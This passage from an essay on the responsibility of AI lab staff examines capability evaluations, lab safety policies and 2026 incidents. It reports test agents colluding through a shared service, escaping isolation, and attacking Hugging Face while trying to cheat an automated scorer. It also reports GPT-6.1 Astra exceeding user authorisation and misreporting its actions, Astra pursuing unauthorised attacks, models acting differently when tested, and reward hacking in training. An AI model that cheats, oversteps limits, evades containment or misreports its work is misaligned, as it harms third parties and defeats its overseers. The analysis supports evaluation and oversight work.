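Jacob Coxon was better placed than most cluster staff to know what he was helping to build, because he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) cites reports that he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. He moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research, but he still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

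He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that OpenAI staff had not really taken in what was at stake. Anthropic staff, he wrote, understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an "arrogant gamble" that a private company should not launch on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

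He objected to the race and where it would lead. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify carrying on. If he is right, the companies' wrong is recklessness. His evidence for it comes mostly from his colleagues' beliefs and incentives rather than from a particular safety failure he witnessed.

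He did not think the race was unstoppable. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he believed the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down. He thought avoiding a global race might take more demanding measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 70% unless governments regulate or the labs slow down together.

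By leaving, Coxon stopped contributing to future training runs, but he couldn't undo his earlier work for OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving to safety research would also have reduced his part in future runs, though he would still have worked for a company he considered reckless. He gave up his Anthropic shares and kept those he had earned at OpenAI. Holding them adds almost nothing to what OpenAI does, and they would probably lose value if people acted on his warnings.

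Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* notes that the researcher accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself. He asked other researchers to demand different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He also asked them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model without a rigorous understanding of how its mind worked. A training team could require that understanding before launching a run. At a company organised like Reflection, the person who checks that everything is ready before the run takes over the whole cluster would be well placed to insist on it.

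## Capability evaluators: how a test can enable or restrain a release

A training team that demanded evidence of safety before a run would need capability evaluators to supply it. If a lab has promised to test its frontier models before release, it also can't release one without the evaluators' work. Evaluators may still seem the least complicit people at a lab, because most of them look for dangers so that somebody can prevent them.

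### From threat model to result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company tests for three abilities that could lead to such harm: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

Each test starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how the AI model would help them. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sets two safety thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could use connected equipment to do all the engineering for such a threat without human help.

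Specialists then write tasks that represent parts of the threat, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Nobody can safely test the whole threat, so the score is only a proxy for it. If the specialists leave out a stage where the model is unusually helpful, they may miss the danger.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The public version of a model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do. Evaluators therefore test a version that almost never refuses, with its most powerful settings and the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because other people may later find better methods.

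Elicitation can greatly change a score. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, someone who lets it try ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.7^10), though they also need to recognise which answer is correct. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the history of its safety policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

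OpenAI compares its automated test results with danger thresholds it set in advance. If the model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may conclude that nothing more is needed. If the evidence is worrying or unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by expert testers. A weak test is therefore most harmful when it produces a low score, because that can end the inquiry.

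The committee also has to use judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, describes the High threshold for hacking as vague and says it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

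### Who can overrule the evaluator

OpenAI puts the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, a second report describes them and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Under the OpenAI framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and he can decide without it. He or his designate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review his decision, and the board can reverse it.

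The framework does restrict what he can approve. A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical must have them during development too. But OpenAI can relax its requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company.

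OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Evaluators therefore now have a part in decisions well before a launch.

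Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release should proceed. They then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

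Anthropic requires wider approval of the report, from the board and the trust themselves, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. That argument is the corporate version of the excuse that a rival would have caused the harm anyway.

No evaluator at either company can veto a release. Staff at both can report a breach of policy, and Anthropic lets them do so anonymously. But if the chief executive considers an alarming result and approves the release anyway, he may not have breached the policy.

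### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, was firmer. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

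Two narrower promises remain, and both apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

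Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is dangerous and the necessary protections aren't ready. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop or publicly change its rules. Under the current policy, its executives can weigh her finding against the model's benefits and what competitors are doing, then proceed without breaking a promise. She therefore has less reason than before to expect her work to stop a dangerous release. Since a person's degree of complicity depends on what she could expect when she acted, the change weakens her defence if she helps with such a release.

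A defender of the change could say the old promise was never very secure, because the company could always rewrite it. The new policy also requires Anthropic to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Those employees can object, but changing executives' minds is harder than holding them to a rule they already accepted.

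The company can also change the threshold an evaluator measures against. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. Both revisions may well be improvements, but executives, rather than the evaluator, still decide what counts as crossing the threshold.

### How evaluation helps a release and how it restrains one

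An evaluator helps a release most directly by clearing it. OpenAI's rules require a report on a new frontier model's capabilities before the model is released to the public, so nearly every route by which a dangerous model could reach the public depends on an evaluator. A careless evaluator may help launch a model that would have been held back after a better test.

Test results also reassure customers and regulators. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Showing a regulator a long safety report may help a company sell its model, even if the tests were poor.

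Evaluators may help in a third, less obvious way, by providing the difficult tasks and scoring method that reinforcement learning needs. If researchers train a model on the tasks from a hacking evaluation, the evaluator has helped to create the ability she was hired to detect. The test also becomes less useful, because a high score may show only that the model was trained on those tasks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping their tasks away from the training teams.

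Evaluation restrains a release when a bad result leads the company to add safeguards, delay the release or warn the public. Safeguards can be expensive, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI says its new requirements for evidence slow its releases. The company also disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra.

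The same result can restrain a release and make it possible, because a company that restricts access to a model in response to its rating may feel able to release it only with those restrictions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Whether such a rating reduces harm depends on what the company would have done without it.

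### Weighing the two effects

A simple calculation can compare them. It is an illustration devised for this comparison of jobs, not a method that the labs use, and its numbers are invented. For a model that really is dangerous, let:

- r0 be the chance that the lab releases it without an evaluation
- r1 be the chance that the lab releases it with one
- s be the chance that the evaluation detects the danger
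- m be the share of the harm that safeguards then remove

If releasing the model without safeguards would cause one unit of harm, the expected harm without an evaluation is r0. With an evaluation it is r1 × (1 − s × m), because safeguards remove the share m only when the test finds the danger. Evaluation reduces harm if:

r1(1 − s·m) < r0

Suppose a favourable report makes executives and customers more confident, so the chance of release rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the test detects the danger 70% of the time and the resulting safeguards remove 80% of the harm, expected harm falls from 0.6 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.56), or 0.396, even though release is more likely. If the test detects the danger only 30% of the time and the safeguards remove half the harm, expected harm rises from 0.6 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.15), or 0.765, so the evaluation enables more harm than it prevents.

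With these chances of release, evaluation helps only if s × m exceeds one third. The product will be too low if executives ignore the results of even an excellent test, or if the test rarely finds anything, however good the safeguards are. If evaluation doesn't make release more likely, it can't increase the expected harm, even if the evaluation is weak.

The calculation assumes that the lab is equally likely to release the model whether or not the test finds the danger. More realistically, a lab might release 95% of the dangerous models that pass and 50% of those that fail. With the weaker test and safeguards, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.74. That is still worse than no evaluation, because most of the harm comes from dangerous models that pass.

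One evaluator's effect can differ from that of the whole programme. Suppose a skilled tester joins the weaker programme and raises the chance of detection from 30% to 50%. In the original calculation, expected harm falls from 0.765 to 0.675, which is an improvement, though the programme is still worse than having none. But if her reputation also makes the lab certain to release the model, expected harm is 0.75, and she has achieved almost nothing. A respected evaluator should therefore be especially careful about how the company uses her name.

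Nobody has measured these four quantities for a real lab, and r0 is particularly hard to estimate. A lab that couldn't evaluate its models might release them anyway, or regulators and customers might reject them.

### When an evaluator's help is justified

The legal scholar Miles Jackson, who proposed the defence of necessity in *Virtuous accomplices in international criminal law*, uses the term "mitigating complicity" for helping a wrongdoer in order to reduce the harm to the victims. For example, an aid worker who brings blankets to a militia's prison helps the militia run it, but also keeps the prisoners warmer.

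If a lab is about to release a dangerous model recklessly, an evaluator's report may help the release go ahead, but it may also lead the company to add a filter that stops a poisoner from getting instructions. That protection counts in her favor because it helps the people the release endangers. Her report would not count in her favor if its main effect were to protect the company from lawsuits.

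She also needs good grounds for expecting the harm to fall. Hoping to make the model safer reduces her shared purpose, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger. Her best evidence is probably how the company treated earlier results. She can reasonably expect executives to add serious safeguards if they did so after the last alarming report, but she has much less reason to think another report will help if they have already ignored two.

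Her justification also depends on her other options. If she could stop the release by refusing to certify the tests or by warning the board, making the release slightly safer isn't enough to justify her part in it. A junior tester with no access to the board has fewer options than the head of the team. The justification never covers hiding or softening a result. A tester who does that makes the danger harder to detect. If the wrong is deceiving the public about the model, she may be a co-principal.

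### Lab staff, outside testers and embedded evaluators

Evaluators on a lab's staff usually know the most about its models, but they often own its stock and work for the people who can overrule them. Outside testers are more independent but have had less access, and until recently they often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its public release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why external testing is inadequate unless the evaluators are embedded in the company. A model can do serious damage inside the company before its release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn from the model itself. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to become an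 embedded evaluator, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the first reason, since it came from models that OpenAI was using internally.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but have roughly an employee's access. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work on these terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

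Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can criticise the redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic's lowest tier of access is much more restrictive. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report under that tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

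These terms affect how complicit an evaluator might be. A METR employee who finds a serious danger can help warn the public, so she has little excuse for staying silent. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to share her findings may be unable to warn anyone outside it. If the company then releases the model anyway, it can still say that independent experts examined it. The reviewer should settle what happens in that case before she starts, when her bargaining power will probably be greatest.

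Evaluators' independence also depends on their financial ties to the lab. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Even an honest Accenture employee may find it hard to write a report that endangers her employer's other contracts.

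Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Better access should make evaluators more likely to detect a danger. But approval from a respected outsider is more persuasive than approval from the company's own staff, so it may also make release more likely. Suppose embedded evaluators detect the danger 90% of the time, and their involvement makes release certain. If safeguards remove 80% of the harm, the expected harm in the earlier calculation is 0.28, lower than before. If executives respond weakly and safeguards remove only 20%, it is 0.82, higher than with no evaluation.

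### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics think safety staff mainly make the labs look good, which they call safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argued that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract consumers. Ellen also warned that research into dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them, and that managers can move safety staff to commercial work. The argument was about technical safety research in general, but it also applies to evaluators.

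A staff member at the careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that a job at a lab, even one unrelated to safety, could be the best career step for some people. Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded researcher refuses the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The company would still have a safety team to show the public, but its staff would lack a colleague who keeps reminding them of the danger. The commenter also thought that a worried engineer might be more persuasive than a worried safety specialist, whose fears are easier to dismiss as part of the job.

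Ellen answered that people shouldn't treat this only as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs, a whole community might realise it needed to restrict their work. Ellen would even prefer less talented, "sketchy-looking" people to take the jobs.

The commenter is probably right about one unknown tester, since her departure would hardly affect the lab's reputation but might make its tests worse. Ellen's argument is stronger when the evaluator is famous, or when many evaluators could leave together, because the lab would then find it harder to reassure anyone. It is weaker if the team regularly forces the lab to change its plans, since losing the team would remove a restraint.

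Evaluators can make safetywashing harder without resigning. They can ask the company to publish the weaknesses of their tests beside the results, including any elicitation methods they had no time to try. They can also ask it to record whether executives followed their advice. If the company refuses both requests but still wants to advertise its evaluators, the evaluators have good reason to suspect that it values their reputations more than their findings.

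## What evaluations changed, and what harm they caused, in 2025 and 2026

Labs rarely publish how executives responded to an evaluator's advice, but they sometimes announce a decision together with the test result that led to it. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI did this for several launches and for one model it decided not to launch. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems, so evaluators may also be accountable for harm that testing causes.

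### Ratings that OpenAI gave as a precaution

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools. The company had no firm evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon but couldn't rule this out, so it treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. The tests may have made little difference, because OpenAI had said a month earlier that it expected its upcoming models to reach this level.

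OpenAI took the same precaution with hacking in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since then, so the rating probably affected later models too.

Precautionary ratings give an evaluator more influence when her results are unclear. If the company adds safeguards whenever its testers can't rule out a danger, an evaluator who admits that her tests were inconclusive helps restrain the release.

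A missing test result can also delay a release. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). It published the weights in August. The extra tests delayed the release by a few weeks, at the last point when a bad result could still have changed the outcome.

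### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned in August 2026, after only a few days of internal tests, that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that those flaws had been in Astra's training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by human experts, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, the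 first time it had given any model that rating.

Two days later the company began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying users to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of testers and had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the time and Astra 8.5%. The company now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

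The tests affected when OpenAI released Astra and who could use its full abilities, but probably not whether the company released it. OpenAI said in August that it would release the model eventually, and did so 27 days after its first warning. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have led the company to tighten its internal security anyway, but the limits on customers' access are harder to explain without the test results.

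The delay could have been expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's decision to pause anyway suggests that it took the result seriously, though it may also have wanted to look careful to future shareholders.

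OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI's evaluators had planted targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking in another set of simulations. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes continued even after the testers had explicitly told it which targets were allowed.

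Neither set of tests used OpenAI's normal safeguards, and AISI noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it could tell the situation was simulated. OpenAI had based its own test on the Hugging Face attack. A model can do well on a test like that and still overstep its instructions in a situation its developers didn't anticipate. AISI ran its simulations before the public release. Either OpenAI had the result by then and released Astra anyway, or some of the most worrying evidence about Astra came too late to affect the launch.

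### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to put an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex that October. Internal testers had found the model better at finishing complex tasks but more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

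The testers had found a problem that access controls can't easily solve. A lab can keep dangerous hacking abilities from most of its customers, but a tendency to exceed instructions could show up in almost any task. This tendency is also closely connected to persistence, which customers want. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness" by giving up on difficult tasks less often, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits.

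OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. It had just stopped tool use by its most capable models after an agent in training reached the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this agent was a different model, but launching a more independent agent so soon after would have been awkward. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company was giving up an upgrade rather than its main product.

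Even so, Jain's explanation relied on specific test results, and no other decision described here gives stronger evidence that evaluators stopped a release. The stop may not be permanent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company treats the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Anthropic's evaluators found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, an earlier and more tightly restricted model. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

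Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards already in place for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, its strongest models for general use. The previous Opus model had lighter biological safeguards than Fable 5, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, so the result may have moved the Opus line into a stricter category. Anthropic might have done this anyway, because it tends to treat a new model as having crossed any threshold that a similar model has crossed.

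Anthropic temporarily set its filters for hacking to block more than necessary while it works on reducing false alarms. This makes the model less convenient for legitimate users, so the company accepted at least a small commercial cost.

The outside testing of Opus 5.5 shows how a limited evaluation can reassure people about things it didn't test. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or whether the model was aligned.

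Anthropic nevertheless wrote in the system card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named METR among the model's external evaluators, in the same paragraph as the alignment results. Anthropic said nothing false, but a customer who knows METR's reputation could easily think METR had approved the model as a whole. METR reduced that risk by publishing the limits of its work on launch day.

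### Results that changed little

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, found more overconfident answers and more cases of the model pretending to be human, but improvements in other kinds of honesty. OpenAI suspected that the test was producing false alarms and said it would investigate, but it had already released the model. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi argued that a company without time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst until it has done so. The evaluators could reasonably have insisted on that rule, although these faults are far less serious than help with weapons.

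In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents during hacking tests. It still released the models, which wasn't necessarily wrong, since "low" may well have been an acceptable level. In agent tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic published that result on launch day too.

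All these cases became public because a company chose to disclose something or a journalist found out. A lab that drops a model before announcing it has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose a lab cancels five models after bad test results and releases four others despite bad results, but only one case of each kind becomes public. Outsiders would miss four times the lab heeded its evaluators and three times it ignored them. Since outsiders don't know which kind of case is more common, they can't tell from the published decisions how often evaluation restrains a lab.

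### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be "highly persistent".

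The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software service, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

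The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

Staff had several chances to stop this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the sequence:

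- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff looked into it and decided that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The security team fixed the faults it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its hacking tests.
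- From 11 July, the agents carried out the main attack on Hugging Face, which reported an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the attack.

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The need to find out what a model can do is a good reason to remove its refusals, but not to leave a test unmonitored. OpenAI already had software that checked the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of trouble, but it wasn't using it on these tests.

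OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, using what it learned. The older version might have missed something, but staff would have had a better chance of noticing the danger with it than without it.

### Test breaches at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff or partners had set up incorrectly. The breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that one or more of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

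These disclosures make it harder to treat the events at OpenAI as an isolated accident. They also suggest that the two companies failed in different ways. At OpenAI, agents got past barriers that staff had tested, while at Anthropic the barriers were wrong from the start. Setting up a test incorrectly is more likely to be negligence than knowingly contributing to a wrong. Still, anyone who runs a hacking test should check whether the model can reach real targets, and Anthropic's breaches dated back more than three months when the company disclosed them.

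### How these incidents change the evaluator's grade

When a customer misuses a released model, the harm also depends on an executive's approval, the customer's choice and a failure of the safeguards, all of which come after the evaluator's work. In a hacking test, nobody else has to make a decision once the evaluator starts the run. If the wrong is running agents without adequate containment, she is about as close to it as anyone at the company.

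She might reply that the agents' behaviour was so abnormal that it broke the causal chain, in Gardner's sense. This would have been plausible in early May, but much less so for anyone who knew by the end of that month that agents were contacting each other and reaching the internet. An evaluator who started a run in July without knowing about this has a better excuse than a colleague who had seen it.

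The evaluator's usual justification, that her work protects the people whom a release would endanger, is also weaker here because Hugging Face was never part of the experiment and had not agreed to any of the risk. The earlier comparison of expected harm with and without an evaluation must therefore also include the harm of testing. A good test could still be worthwhile if that harm is small, so the evaluator should try to reduce it before the run begins.

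The people who chose and prepared the tasks share responsibility for the attack with the evaluators, because they could have looked for impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove the agents' behaviour, though some of the 198 may just have been very hard. ExploitGym's developers hadn't meant to include impossible tasks, but a lab can still remove a task that no model has solved, or make sure that an agent can safely give up on it.

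Researchers who trained the internal model also contributed. OpenAI found only after the attack that agents had increasingly tried to cheat during one training run that helped produce the model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for succeeding. Nobody intended this, so the researchers' responsibility depends on whether they should have looked earlier for cheating, which is a well-known problem.

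The infrastructure staff had a reasonable defence at first, because they had tested the isolated environment and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. That defence was less convincing after 4 July, because by then they knew that agents had compromised the shared service once. Rebuilding it and closing the known faults was therefore a weak basis for restarting the same kind of test.

How much blame the on-call staff deserve for letting the run continue on 27 June depends on what they could have known that day. They are the easiest to blame in hindsight, since a different decision might have prevented the attack two weeks later. But if nobody had told them what the other team had seen in May, the alert may have looked like a limited technical problem. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests its staff had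 too little guidance in June.

Managers probably bear the most responsibility, because it was their job to decide which tests to monitor, how warnings reach senior staff and who can approve a restart, and those decisions affected every run. In this respect they resemble the officials who set the terms of entry to the Rwandan camps. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Their ignorance reduces their blame for approving the restart, but it doesn't excuse whoever was responsible for making sure such warnings reached them.

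Labs also hire contractors to build or run hacking tests. If a contractor's engineer mistakenly leaves a test connected to the internet, she is as directly involved in the resulting breach as a lab employee would be. The lab is still responsible for checking the set-up. The contract may determine which company pays for the damage, but it doesn't change how careless either company's staff were.

These judgements about OpenAI's staff are tentative because the outside investigation was mostly about the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover and could redact any non-public information. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI handled the incident. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.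 It acknowledged that it had considered the risk that companies might stop inviting investigators when making judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. METR itself has called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would also need to find out which employees saw each warning and what authority they had to act on it in order to divide responsibility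 fairly.

OpenAI's new rules will make some of these questions easier to answer next time. After the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An employee who lets a run continue after that would be ignoring an explicit instruction, and would have much less excuse than the people on call on 27 June.

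## Product, growth and sales staff: user harm and revenue for training

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that a new version of ChatGPT was behaving oddly, but the company released it because the people who had tried it liked it. Product and growth staff help make decisions like this, so they can contribute directly to harming users. They and the sales staff may also contribute to a different wrong, the reckless training of the next model, by bringing in the money that pays for it.

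### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

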